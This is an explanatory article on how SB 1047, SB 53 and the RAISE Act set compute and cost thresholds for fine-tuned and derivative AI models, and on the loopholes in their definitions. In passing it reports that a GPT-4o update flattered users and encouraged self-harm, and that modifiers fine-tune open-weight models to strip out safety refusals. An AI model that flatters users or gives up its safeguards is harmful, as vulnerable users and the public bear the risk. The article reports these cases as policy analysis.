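# Fine-tuned and modified AI models in California's SB 1047 and SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act

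## What a modified model is, and the three questions it puts to a law

In 2024 and 2025, lawmakers in California and New York passed three bills on the most powerful artificial intelligence (AI) models. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first, Senate Bill 1047 (SB 1047), in September 2024. A year later he signed SB 53, which his office presented as the first law of its kind in the country (Office of the Governor of California, 2025, *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry*). New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act, the RAISE Act, became law in December 2025 and takes effect on 1 January 2027. The bills address rare but very large harms, such as an AI system helping someone build a biological weapon or carrying out a cyberattack with no human in charge. To reduce the risk, each bill requires the companies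 that train the largest models to publish safety procedures and report serious incidents.

A company usually keeps training a model after its first training, and customers adapt the model to their own work. If the company has published the model's parameters, anyone with suitable hardware can also alter a copy and pass it on. So a law about models needs a rule for changed models, and it needs to distinguish the original developer, who first trained the model, from the modifier, who changes a model that someone else first trained.

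### How developers make a model, and how it changes afterwards

A large AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, given by a number called a weight. The weights determine how the model turns an input, such as a question, into an output, such as an answer. Training adjusts the weights to improve the outputs.

A model acquires most of its knowledge during its original training, which engineers call pre-training. A language model receives a passage of text and predicts the next token, a word or fragment of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the weights slightly to make the right token more likely, and the process repeats over an enormous body of text. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, pre-training takes weeks or months and uses tens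 or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Pre-training produces a base model, which has broad knowledge but is not yet much use as an assistant. It may well follow a question with more questions, because text on the internet often does the same.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital supplier, for example, might train a general model further on radiological images. A late text of SB 1047, archived online as AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), defines fine-tuning as adjusting a trained model's weights "by exposing it to additional data". Developers also use fine-tuning to make a model refuse dangerous requests. Because this training also works by changing the weights, later training can undo it.

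In reinforcement learning, the model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. Developers usually use scores based on human preferences to make an assistant more helpful or better behaved. Reinforcement learning can also make a model much better at solving problems when a program can check the answers, as in mathematics or computer code. Developers have used it to train "reasoning" models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that since January 2025 capability gains have come increasingly from such later training, and from extra computing when a model is used, rather than from larger models alone.

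Knowledge distillation trains one model, the student, on a more powerful one, the teacher, or on the teacher's outputs. The student learns to imitate answers from a model that its developer spent a great deal to build. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, used outputs from its R1 reasoning model to fine-tune DeepSeek-V3 for a reported $10,000 or so, not counting the cost of V3's original training. Some researchers have produced highly capable models with as few as 1,000 examples from a teacher. Distillation cannot by itself advance the frontier, because it needs a stronger model to copy from. But it can spread frontier abilities cheaply, and the student's developer can do it without having the teacher's weights.

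A developer can also change what a model can do without changing its weights. They can connect it to a web browser, a database or a program that runs code, or add "scaffolding", software that lets the model plan a task and work through it step by step. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that combines several models, including GPT-5, with a chat window, content filters and web access. Such filters are separate from the weights, so removing one requires no training. SB 1047's term "post-training modification" covered fine-tuning, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards and combination with other software.

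### Why the original developer loses control of open weights

How much an outsider can change a model depends on what access the original developer gives. Some companies offer only a website or an app. Others let customers send requests from their own software, or fine-tune a model through a hosted service, as OpenAI has done with GPT-5. In each case the weights remain on computers that the company or its partners run. With an open-weight model, such as Meta's Llama 4 or DeepSeek's R1, anyone can download, run and alter the weights. People often call such models "open source", though most of their developers withhold the training data and code.

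A company that hosts its model can monitor use, limit it, investigate abuse, update the safeguards, cut off a customer or withdraw the model. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for limiting access to the most capable systems, lists these controls and notes that the developer loses all of them over a downloaded copy. Anyone who has the copy can fine-tune it, remove its safety mechanisms, compress it to run on cheaper machines, build it into an autonomous agent and redistribute the result, without the developer's help or knowledge.

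In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a hosted model, and outside testers found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the previous version. It had no such option with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model it released that August. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) puts that model's downloads at more than 3 million a month from a single site. A hosting site can delete its own copy, which will stop casual users, but it cannot delete the copies already on other people's machines.

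Many modifiers use this freedom for harmless or useful purposes, such as adapting models to languages that large companies neglect, keeping private data on their own machines, or looking for flaws that the original developer missed. But Casper and colleagues report that modifiers have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable safeguards. Even benign fine-tuning can bring out harmful behaviour in a model that was fairly safe before. Casper and colleagues think technical defences can only make tampering harder, because a modifier with enough data and enough fine-tuning can undo any model's safeguards.

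### Counting a model's training compute

All three bills use training compute to help decide which models are large enough to regulate. Training compute is the total number of integer or floating-point operations, such as multiplying two numbers, used to train a model. It is not the number a computer can perform each second. The main threshold in the bills is 10^26 operations, a 1 followed by 26 zeros.

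Nobody counts the operations one at a time. For a language model, engineers estimate them with a rule of thumb:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters here means essentially the number of weights. The 6 comes from the arithmetic of training. To process one token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to correct each weight takes about four more. (Some models use only part of the network for each token, and for those the formula takes only the parameters in use.)

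The European Commission (2025), in guidelines for the European Union's AI Act, allows for an estimate based on a model's architecture, as here, or one based on the hardware. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reproduces an example of each. The first is a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens:

6 × (3.8 × 10^9) × (3.3 × 10^12) ≈ 7.5 × 10^22 operations

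The American threshold is about 1,300 times higher. A model with one trillion parameters trained on 17 trillion tokens would just exceed it, at 1.02 × 10^26 operations.

The hardware method estimates operations from the time chips spend running. In the other example, a model took 370,000 chip-hours on Nvidia's H100 processors, for an estimated 6.5 × 10^23 operations. That is roughly 490 trillion operations per second for each chip, about half the H100's rated maximum for this kind of work, which is a realistic allowance for time the chips spend waiting for data. The hardware method is useful for reinforcement learning, where the simple formula can undercount because the model has to generate answers before they can be scored, and generating them also takes operations.

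A modification can take far less compute than the original training. By the same arithmetic, fine-tuning the trillion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens, a lot of text for most businesses, would take 6 × 10^22 operations, or about 0.06 percent of the compute used in the original training.

A legislator worried about bioweapons might use training compute, the number of calculations used to train a model, to decide which models to examine first. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, argue that compute is the most suitable metric available for this first filter. It correlates with a model's capabilities and risks, and outsiders can verify it. A company can also estimate compute before training starts, but it can't test a model for dangerous abilities until the model is built. Heim and Koessler want the number to trigger closer scrutiny and do not treat it as a measure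 of danger. They advise against using it alone to decide which safeguards a model needs.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) describes compute as a "very imperfect proxy" for risk. Compute only roughly predicts capability, and capability only roughly predicts risk, so the errors build up. In *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Governor Newsom wrote that smaller, specialised models might prove as dangerous as the ones SB 1047 covered, or more so, and that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public false comfort.

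Compute is an even less reliable proxy for modified models. Heavy reinforcement learning at least adds to the compute count. Distillation can give a student model abilities far beyond what its own compute would suggest, and new tools can add abilities with no training at all. Removing safeguards may take a tiny fraction of the original compute and still make the copy far more dangerous if misused. Compute is therefore a fair guide to who originally built a powerful model, but a much weaker guide to who made one dangerous.

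### Three questions for a law

In the trillion-parameter example, the original developer trains the model using 1.02 × 10^26 operations and publishes the weights. A start-up downloads a copy and fine-tunes it on chemistry papers using 6 × 10^22 operations, after which the model no longer refuses requests for help with weapons. The start-up posts its version online. A stranger finds it and uses it in an attack that kills many people.

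Does the changed model count as a regulated model? The law could treat the start-up's version as the original model, as a new model that must qualify by itself, or as something outside its scope. If fine-tuning can create a new model, the law must also set how much is enough. The drafters tried several measures: a share of the original compute (the 25 percent rule in SB 1047), a fixed amount of compute combined with a minimum cost (that bill's later $10 million test), and a running total that adds later training to the original run (SB 53 and the final RAISE Act). The choice matters most for those who extensively modify someone else's model. The start-up used only 0.06 percent of the original compute, far below the 25 percent threshold.

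One question is whether the modifier is a regulated developer. Duties fall on people and companies, so a law can cover a changed model without covering the start-up that changed it. Imposing full duties on every modifier would burden students and small firms that could never have paid for the original training. But if modifiers have no duties, there may be no one obliged to test the changed version, since the original developer may not know it exists.

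Who is responsible for harm done with the changed copy? The original developer supplied nearly all of the capability and chose to publish it, the start-up made the change that mattered, and the stranger committed the crime. A real case could easily be more complicated, because open-weight models often pass through several modifiers in several countries, and Casper and colleagues point out that this makes accountability harder to establish. The answer depends largely on what the original developer could have foreseen and prevented before it gave up control. A court may also hold someone liable for harm under ordinary law even if no AI statute regulates them.

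### Timeline of the three bills

New York's RAISE Act exists in two versions. The bill entered the state Senate in March 2025, and Plural Policy's legislative tracking page, *S 6953* (2025), records that both chambers passed it on 12 June. The sponsors announced Governor Kathy Hochul's signature in the New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* (2025). Hochul had signed on the understanding that the legislature would revise the text, and the resulting amendments bring the Act close to SB 53, according to the law firm review in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the 2025 article, replaced it with a new one and set the start date.

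| Date | Bill | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February 2024 | SB 1047 | Introduced in California |
| 29 September 2024 | SB 1047 | Vetoed |
| March 2025 | RAISE Act | Introduced in New York |
| 12 June 2025 | RAISE Act | Passed by both chambers |
| 29 September 2025 | SB 53 | Signed |
| 19 December 2025 | RAISE Act | Signed |
| January 2026 | SB 53 | In force |
| 27 March 2026 | RAISE Act | Amendments signed |
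| 1 January 2027 | RAISE Act | In force, as amended |

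## February to June 2024: SB 1047 first exempts derivative models, then adds a 25 percent rule

When Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, his draft treated any altered copy of a model as a "derivative model", no matter how much had been changed, and left nearly all the duties with whoever had trained the original. In June Wiener added a limit, which stayed in the bill for about two weeks. Under it, a model fine-tuned with more than 25 percent of the original training compute would no longer count as a derivative.

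### Derivative models in the first drafts

As introduced, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined a derivative model as one "that is a derivative of another artificial intelligence model". This definition is circular, but the bill gave two examples, a modified or unmodified copy of a model and a combination of a model with other software. It excluded only "an entirely independently trained artificial intelligence model". Under this definition, the start-up that fine-tuned a downloaded model on chemistry papers would have made a derivative, as would someone who copied the file without changing it or a firm that added its own chat window to the model.

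The bill's duties concerned "covered models", which in February meant models trained with more than 10^26 operations or likely to perform about as well. The main duties applied only to a covered model "that is not a derivative model". The bill defined a developer as anyone who "creates, owns, or otherwise has responsibility for" a model, which seems broad enough to include someone who modifies a model. The definition excluded "an application developer using sourced models", a phrase the bill did not define.

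Before training a nonderivative covered model, the developer had to decide whether it could make a "positive safety determination". This meant it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that the model would have, or come close to having, a hazardous capability, such as making it much easier to build a weapon that causes mass casualties. The developer also had to leave a margin for safety and account for possible later modifications of any kind. A capability counted as hazardous even if the model refused dangerous requests at release and showed the capability only after outside experts had fine-tuned it to bring it out.

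A developer that could not make the determination needed a written safety protocol. The protocol had to give reasonable assurance that the developer would neither produce a dangerous model nor enable someone else to produce a dangerous derivative, or that its safeguards would prevent critical harms. Before training, the developer also had to consider whether someone might use a derivative to cause such a harm, and it could not begin if an unreasonable risk remained.

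Under the California Legislature's text of 8 April 2024, the developer of the "nonderivative version" had further duties at release. It needed reasonable safeguards to stop people from using the model, or a derivative of it, to cause a critical harm, and it had to set "reasonable requirements" for the developers of derivatives. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), a staff analysis of the March version, lists the same duties. A modifier could therefore have obligations, but they would come from the original developer, presumably through a licence, and not from the state.

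On 16 April Wiener made the safety determination optional and renamed it a "limited duty exemption". Under this version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a developer could claim the exemption or accept the full set of duties. Either way, the developer still had to account for later modifications. The definition of a derivative model did not change.

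This arrangement makes sense for small modifications because it spares students and small firms and leaves the duties with the company that decides whether to publish the weights.

### An exemption with no upper limit

The first version of the bill treated a modified copy of a model as a derivative even if the modification was large. Suppose one company publishes a model trained with a little over 10^26 operations, and a second company downloads it and trains it with another 10^27. The second company has done about ten times as much training as the first, and may well have produced abilities that the first could not have tested for. But because its model began as a copy, it was not "entirely independently trained" and still counted as a derivative. The duties to guard against its misuse therefore stayed with the first company.

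In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, the AI commentator Zvi Mowshowitz, who supported the bill, wrote that the biggest issue with the early drafts was that anyone who released open weights was potentially liable for unrelated models that other people later trained on top of them. In From the New World's *Block SB 1047*, an opponent accused the bill's drafters of using the derivative standard to target open source, one complaint in a wider dispute over liability that ran through the summer. The drafts required only "reasonable" safeguards, and a court might have decided that no reasonable developer could have prepared for a tenfold retraining, but a company deciding whether to publish its weights could not count on that.

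The same wording let the second company avoid the main duties. Anyone planning a run of 10^27 operations could start from an open-weight model instead of from scratch, and the result would count as a derivative. If the starting model was too small and too weak to be a covered model, its original developer had no duties either, so nobody would have had to test the new model, even though it might have been the most powerful in the world.

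*Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), a later analysis of the bill by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, identifies an even easier loophole. A derivative did not have to belong to someone else, so a developer could train a covered model, copy it unaltered to other hardware, and treat the copy as exempt. A court would probably have been reluctant to accept this, but the definition did not rule it out.

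On 20 May, the day before the Senate passed the bill by 32 votes to 1, Wiener wrote in *An Open Letter to the AI Community* (Wiener, 2024) that he was considering changes to the definitions of "covered model" and "derivative model" after meeting people from start-ups, universities and the open-source community. He defended the bill's basic structure, writing that people tinkering with open weights at home would have no duties because the requirements applied only to the developer that trained the original model, and only if that model was more powerful than any yet released. The original developer would have to be able to shut down the copies it held, but not copies that other people had downloaded.

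### The 25 percent rule

The amendment came on 5 June. The California Legislature's text of 5 June 2024 kept the old definition of a derivative model and added a second exclusion, for a model whose fine-tuning took more than 25 percent of the compute used to train the original model. In other words, a model stopped being a derivative if:

fine-tuning compute ÷ original training compute > 0.25

A modified model at exactly 25 percent was still a derivative. Only fine-tuning counted toward the limit, and this version defined fine-tuning as later training "with new data". A developer could therefore connect the model to any number of tools, or remove every content filter around it, and it would still be a derivative.

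Mowshowitz wanted the bill to state plainly that fine-tuning included further training in the style of pre-training. The definition already seems broad enough to cover this, since it doesn't limit the size or type of the later training. The words "new data" leave a little room for argument, for example about whether the definition covers someone who trains the model again on its original data.

The table applies the rule to three base models, and then to one modification of 3×10^25 operations.

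| Original training compute | 25 percent of it | 3×10^25 as a share of the original | Is the result still a derivative? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×10^25 | 10^25 | 75 percent | No |
| 10^26 | 2.5×10^25 | 30 percent | No |
| 4×10^26 | 10^26 | 7.5 percent | Yes |

The modifier does the same amount of training in each row, but takes over from the original developer only on the two smaller bases. The rule is a reasonable way to decide who did most of the work, but an odd way to judge danger, because it gives the modifier the most leeway with the base that is probably the most capable. On a base trained with 10^27 operations, a modifier could use 2.5×10^26, two and a half times the bill's compute threshold for a new model, and still have a derivative. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines also use a relative test, with the threshold at one third of the original compute.

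The start-up with the chemistry papers would have needed over 400 times as much fine-tuning to cross the line.

### Finding out the size of the base

To apply a relative test, a modifier has to know how much compute went into the original. Anyone with the weights can count the parameters, but the usual estimate also needs the number of training tokens, which the file does not reveal. The June text therefore required original developers that allowed fine-tuning to give modifiers enough information to tell whether they had reached the threshold. Mowshowitz put it this way: "tell us how many flops you trained on, so we can divide by four." (Flops here means operations.)

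This duty applied only to developers of covered models that had no limited duty exemption. The developer of the 4×10^25 base model in the table would not have had to disclose anything, and neither would the developer of a much larger model that qualified for the exemption. Anyone modifying either model would have had to rely on whatever its developer chose to publish.

The 25 percent threshold is even harder to calculate when several developers modify a model in turn. According to the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, which explains later changes to the bill, open models may already have had an unknown amount of fine-tuning before their release. If one developer adds 15 percent to a base model and publishes the result, and another adds 15 percent more, their combined fine-tuning exceeds 25 percent, though neither developer's share does. The June wording did not specify whether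 the threshold covered each developer's own training or all fine-tuning since the original run. If it covered all fine-tuning, the second developer could have crossed it without knowing.

### Did anyone answer for a model past the line?

A model that fell outside the derivative category was a covered model only if it met the definition of that term, which the 5 June amendment had also narrowed. The amended definition dropped the alternative test based on performance and included only models trained with more than 10^26 operations, at a cost of more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

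If a developer trains a base model with just over 10^26 operations and someone else modifies it with another 3×10^25, the result is no longer a derivative. Whether it is a covered model depends on which training counts. If all the training that shaped the weights counts, the total is about 1.3×10^26 operations, and the model meets the compute test. If only the modifier's own run counts, the total is 3×10^25, which falls short of the test, and the modifier has no duties under the bill. In that case, no developer is regulated for the modified version, because the original developer's duties cover only the model it released and derivatives of that model.

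The first reading is better. The bill's test was how much computing power a model "was trained using," which most naturally means all the computing power that went into it, and the bill defined fine-tuning as a form of training. It also required courts to interpret its provisions liberally to serve its purposes, and leaving out heavily modified models would have served none of them. But no clause expressly required adding the computing power from the two training runs together. When the Assembly committee rewrote the definition later that month, it listed heavily fine-tuned models as a separate kind of covered model, which would hardly have been necessary if the June wording had been clear.

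Under the cost test, coverage also depended on the price of compute. Mowshowitz cited rough estimates by Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, that 10^26 operations would cost about $70 million, or $110 million on rented A100s, an older Nvidia chip. At the higher price, the base and the modification together cost about $143 million, enough for the modified model to be covered if both runs count. At the lower price, they cost about $91 million, so neither the modified model nor the base would be covered, even if both runs count.

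If the base model took 4×10^26 operations to train, a modifier who passes the 25 percent line must use more than 10^26 new operations, which meets the compute threshold whether or not the original training counts. If only the new run counted, though, it could still cost less than $100 million at Clark's lower price. If the base model took 4×10^25 operations, adding 3×10^25 brings the total to only 7×10^25, which is below the threshold on any reading. That outcome is easier to defend, since a model trained from scratch with the same total would not have been covered.

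The amendment closed the worst part of the earlier loophole. If a company added 10^27 operations to a small open-weight model, the result would now be nonderivative and would meet the compute test however the operations were counted. It would also meet the cost test at either of Clark's prices.

### How readers took the change

Mowshowitz objected to the narrower definition of a covered model, with its $100 million test, but welcomed the amendment's clarifications. He labelled the 25 percent rule, which was essentially what he had suggested, "The Big Fix". He wrote that above the threshold the modifier became responsible for the model, while below it the original developer had done most of the work and should bear the consequences. MultiState's *California Narrows Its Model-Level AI Proposal*, a policy tracker's account of the amendment, quoted this explanation. Neither account mentioned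 that a model could stop being the original developer's responsibility without becoming anyone else's covered model.

The Assembly committee's staff worried more about modifications below the threshold. They doubted that an original developer could guarantee a model's safety against everything a modifier might do with nearly a third of the original compute. By their figures, which came partly from a leak, OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on 13 trillion tokens. OpenAI's guidance suggested that fine-tuning began to change a model's behaviour after 50 to 100 examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens, which is one 65-millionth of that amount. The staff were discussing a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations, which the committee proposed in place of the 25 percent rule, but the 25 percent rule raises much the same problem.

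The committee approved its amendments on 18 June by 8 votes to 0. LegiScan's *CA SB1047* (2024), a record of the bill's progress, dates the next amended text to 20 June, fifteen days after the 25 percent rule first appeared.

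## July and August 2024: a fixed compute threshold and a $10 million test

The Assembly committee's rewrite replaced the 25 percent rule with a fixed threshold of 3×10^25 operations. From 20 June, the bill treated any covered model fine-tuned with at least that much compute as a new covered model, however large the original was. In August Wiener added a requirement that the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. The final bill kept both tests, but one clause combined them so awkwardly that, on a literal reading, most fine-tuned models fell outside the bill's definitions.

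### A fixed number replaces the 25 percent rule

Under the California Legislature's text of 3 July 2024, a model was a "covered model" if a developer trained it with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or if someone created it by fine-tuning an existing covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations, regardless of cost. A copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations was a "covered model derivative", the bill's new term for a version that remained the original developer's responsibility.

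Staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2024) explained that responsibility for the model would switch to the modifier at the threshold. The law firm Foley & Lardner (2024) likewise listed copies fine-tuned with less than 3×10^25 operations as derivatives. Between them, the two definitions covered every fine-tuned copy of a covered model, which the 25 percent rule had not clearly done. (A copy fine-tuned with exactly 3×10^25 operations met both, an overlap unlikely to trouble anyone.)

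To apply a fixed threshold, a modifier has to count its own operations and know whether the original is a covered model, but it doesn't need to know exactly how much compute went into the original. The change also made the rule stricter for originals trained with more than 1.2×10^26 operations, the point at which the old limit of 25 percent equals the new limit of 3×10^25. For an original trained with 10^27 operations, the new limit is 3 percent of the original compute, while the earlier rule would have let a modifier use up to 2.5×10^26 operations before taking on the developer's duties.

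Even so, 3×10^25 operations was a very large amount of fine-tuning. The committee's staff estimated that the most advanced models of mid-2024 had used about a tenth of the compute needed for a covered model. By that estimate, a developer would have reached the fine-tuning threshold only by using roughly three times as much compute as had gone into training one of those models.

The July text let a new state body, the Frontier Model Division, change both compute thresholds by regulation from 2027. Companies training new models were still protected by the $100 million test, which only the legislature could lower, but modifiers had no equivalent protection. The division was supposed to follow the scientific literature and target the riskiest models, but it could in principle have set a fine-tuning threshold low enough for a start-up to reach.

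### The August amendment

In the *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview*, Nathan Calvin of the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which co-sponsored the bill, announced a "permanent fine-tuning threshold" to protect open-source work. Anyone who used less than $10 million of compute to fine-tune a covered model would not be a developer and would have no obligations. No agency could change the figure. Mowshowitz writes in *Guide to SB 1047* that Anthropic was behind many of the changes in this last round.

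The Assembly amended the bill on 19 August and again on 22 August, then passed it on 28 August. The Senate approved the amended bill the next day. The enrolled text, the version that went to Governor Newsom, contains the final definitions.

Until the end of 2026, a **covered model** was either a model trained with more than 10^26 operations at a cost of more than $100 million, or a model created by fine-tuning a covered model with at least 3×10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million. The cost was based on the average market price of cloud compute at the start of the work, "as reasonably assessed by the developer". Salaries and data did not count, and a company that owned its chips had to use the same market price as one that rented them.

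A **covered model derivative** could be any of four kinds of copy:

1. an exact copy of a covered model;
2. a copy with post-training modifications "unrelated to fine-tuning";
3. a copy fine-tuned with no more than 3×10^25 operations, "the cost of which" exceeded $10 million;
4. a copy combined with other software.

A **developer** was a person who performed the "initial training" of a covered model, either by training a model with enough compute at sufficient cost or by fine-tuning an existing covered model or derivative with more compute and money than the covered-model definition specified. **Fine-tuning** meant adjusting the weights of a trained covered model or derivative "by exposing it to additional data". **Post-training modification** was a much broader term for a change to the model's capabilities "by any means", including fine-tuning.

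In July the definitions of developer and fine-tuning mentioned only covered models. The final text sensibly added derivatives to both. Even an unmodified copy is a derivative, so a company that downloads open weights and trains them further is, strictly speaking, fine-tuning a derivative. But the drafters did not add derivatives to the definition of a covered model, which still required someone to fine-tune "a covered model". On the strictest reading, fine-tuning a downloaded copy could never have produced a new covered model. That would have defeated the rule in the case it was meant for, so a court would surely have treated the copy as a covered model for this purpose.

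### Who could change the numbers

The August amendments dropped the planned Frontier Model Division and gave its power over the thresholds to the existing Government Operations Agency. Under the California Legislature's final text, the agency had to issue regulations updating both compute thresholds by 1 January 2027 and every year after that. It had to consider how much compute had gone into models that seemed reasonably likely to cause a critical harm, any similar thresholds in federal rules, and the views of academics, industry and the open-source community. A nine-member Board of Frontier Models had to approve the regulations. If the agency missed the deadline, the thresholds of 10^26 and 3×10^25 stayed in force until it acted.

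The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* states that the agency could not change the monetary thresholds. They would rise each year from 2026 in line with California's consumer price index.

But the inflation clause applied only to the dollar figures in the definition of a covered model, so the $10 million in the definition of a derivative stayed fixed. After 3 percent inflation, a modifier would have had to spend more than $10.3 million to create a new covered model. A fine-tune that took 4×10^25 operations and cost $10.1 million would then have been too cheap to be a covered model and too large to be a derivative. Few fine-tunes would fall in such a narrow range, but the same two definitions left a much larger gap.

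### What 3×10^25 operations cost

To see which test decided the matter in practice, suppose that an Nvidia H100 chip performs 1.4×10^18 useful operations an hour and rents for $2 an hour. That speed is about 390 trillion operations a second, or about 40 percent of the chip's rated maximum. It is a slightly more cautious assumption than the European Commission's worked example, in which each chip performed about 1.8×10^18 operations an hour. The $2 price is a round-number assumption.

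3×10^25 ÷ (1.4×10^18) ≈ 21.4 million chip-hours

21.4 million × $2 ≈ $43 million

At the same price, $10 million buys 5 million chip-hours, or about 7×10^24 operations, which is less than a quarter of the compute threshold. A modifier would therefore spend $10 million before reaching that threshold, and whether it had made a new covered model would depend on the compute test.

| Price of an H100-hour | Cost of 3×10^25 operations | What $10 million buys | Test that is harder to meet |
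|---|---|---|---|
| $2.00 | $43 million | 7×10^24 operations | Compute |
| $0.50 | $10.7 million | 2.8×10^25 operations | Compute, just |
| $0.20 | $4.3 million | 7×10^25 operations | Cost |

After a fourfold fall in price, the two tests set nearly the same threshold. They are equal at about 47 cents an hour, and below that price the cost test determines the outcome. Inflation would have made this happen slightly sooner. Three years at 3 percent would raise the $10 million to $10.9 million, enough for the cost test to determine the outcome at 50 cents.

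The assumed price could be quite wrong without changing the result for 2024. In June, Mowshowitz had cited Jack Clark's estimates that 10^26 operations would cost $70 million or $110 million. At those rates, 3×10^25 operations would cost $21 million or $33 million, both well above $10 million.

In August Mowshowitz presumed that the cost of 3×10^25 operations would drop below $10 million by January 2027. That meant a fall of more than three quarters from $43 million in under two and a half years, or a little more than half from Clark's lower figure. He expected the dollar tests to decide most cases from then on, and few modifiers ever to reach the fine-tuning threshold.

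His forecast also affects how much power the agency had. He argued that the agency could raise the compute thresholds but not usefully lower them, because the dollar tests would still apply. That holds once compute is cheap, but at $2 an hour the agency could have cut the fine-tuning threshold from 3×10^25 to about 7×10^24 before the $10 million test made further cuts pointless.

For new models, the cost test would have become the deciding one much sooner. At $2 an hour, 10^26 operations cost about $143 million, so a 30 percent fall in price would cut that to $100 million. At $1 an hour, a model trained with 1.2×10^26 operations would cost about $86 million and would not be a covered model. Fine-tuning could not then make it one, however much anyone spent, because the fine-tuning route applied only to models derived from a covered model.

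### The gap in the definition of a derivative

The natural way to write the August amendment would have been to make a fine-tuned copy a new covered model if it passed both tests, and a derivative if it failed either. The final text did the first part. But the third item in the list of derivatives, the fine-tuning clause, required a copy to stay within the compute limit and also to cost *more* than $10 million. Applied literally, the two definitions gave these results:

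| Fine-tuning compute | Cost of $10 million or less | Cost above $10 million |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 3×10^25 operations | Neither | Covered model derivative |
| More than 3×10^25 operations | Neither | New covered model |

The start-up that fine-tuned a model on chemistry papers used 6×10^22 operations, which cost about $86,000 at the assumed price. It used far too little compute to create a new covered model and spent far too little to create a derivative under the fine-tuning clause. The same was true of almost every other fine-tune that anyone was likely to make. The original developer remained responsible for modifications costing between $10 million and $43 million, which only a few companies in the world could afford.

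At $2 an hour, no fine-tune could have exceeded the compute limit for less than $10 million (the bottom left of the table). Once the price fell below 47 cents an hour, some could have. Every fine-tune within the limit would then have cost less than $10 million, so the top right of the table would have been empty and the fine-tuning clause would have covered nothing.

Published accounts of the bill differ on what the clause meant. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Legislature Passes Bills Regulating AI* (2024) restates it as written, with the cost above $10 million. Inside Global Tech, a legal blog, gives the requirement for a fine-tuned derivative as *at least* 3×10^25 operations, but that was part of the test for a new covered model. The *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary* describes a derivative as any copy or modified version of a covered model, with no compute or cost limit.

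Mowshowitz wrote that the original developer remained responsible for a fine-tune that fell below either threshold. Consumer Watchdog, an advocacy group, also understood the original developer to be responsible for fine-tunes costing less than $10 million. Calvin's overview stated that small modifiers had no obligations but did not address whether the original developer was responsible for their fine-tunes.

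### Could a court have closed it?

A court would have had good reasons to side with Mowshowitz. The bill was to be read liberally. The July version of the fine-tuning clause had no cost condition, so it plainly included cheap fine-tunes. Calvin presented the August change as protection for people who modify open models, and did not suggest that it was also meant to release original developers from responsibility for the most common kind of modification.

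The wording of the fine-tuning clause looks like a copying error. It repeats the cost condition from the definition of a covered model word for word, including "as reasonably assessed by the developer". In that definition, the modifier is the developer and can easily work out what it spent. But the fine-tuning clause applies to modifiers too small to be developers, so the original developer would have to assess the cost of work it might not know about.

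The simplest repair is to ignore the cost condition and restore the July meaning. That would have covered the start-up's model, but not a fine-tune that used more than 3×10^25 operations after computing had become cheap. To cover both, a court would have to count any fine-tuned copy that failed either the compute test or the cost test as a derivative. This reading fits the sponsors' purpose best, but it gives "exceeds ten million dollars" almost the opposite meaning.

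A company facing a penalty would have objected to that. Courts normally enforce plain words, and the legislature had the clearer July wording in front of it when it adopted the new one. Because fines for a first violation could reach 10 percent of the cost of the compute used to train the covered model, the company could also fairly argue that it was entitled to rely on the text. But under the literal reading, the original developer would avoid responsibility in nearly every realistic case and be responsible in a few very expensive ones. A court would probably have rejected that reading, because it is hard to see why anyone would have wanted such a rule.

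Other provisions would have softened the effect of a literal reading. The fourth item in the list covered a copy "combined with other software", with no limit on compute or cost. The bill treated a fine-tuned copy as still a copy, so the start-up's model might have become a derivative as soon as someone built it into an app. But on that reading, the fourth item would also have covered fine-tunes large enough to be new covered models. The original developer's duty to test for the risks of post-training modifications was a firmer safeguard. That term included fine-tuning of any size, so the developer would have had to consider cheap fine-tuning before release, whether or not the result counted as a derivative.

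Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, so no court had to decide.

### Adding to a model below the threshold

The fine-tuning route applied only to models built from a covered model, and many powerful models would have been slightly too small to count as covered. Suppose one company trains a model with 8×10^25 operations and publishes the weights, and a second company adds 5×10^25. The finished model has had 1.3×10^26 operations of training, which would cost about $186 million at the assumed price, but the second company's share is well below both 10^26 operations and $100 million.

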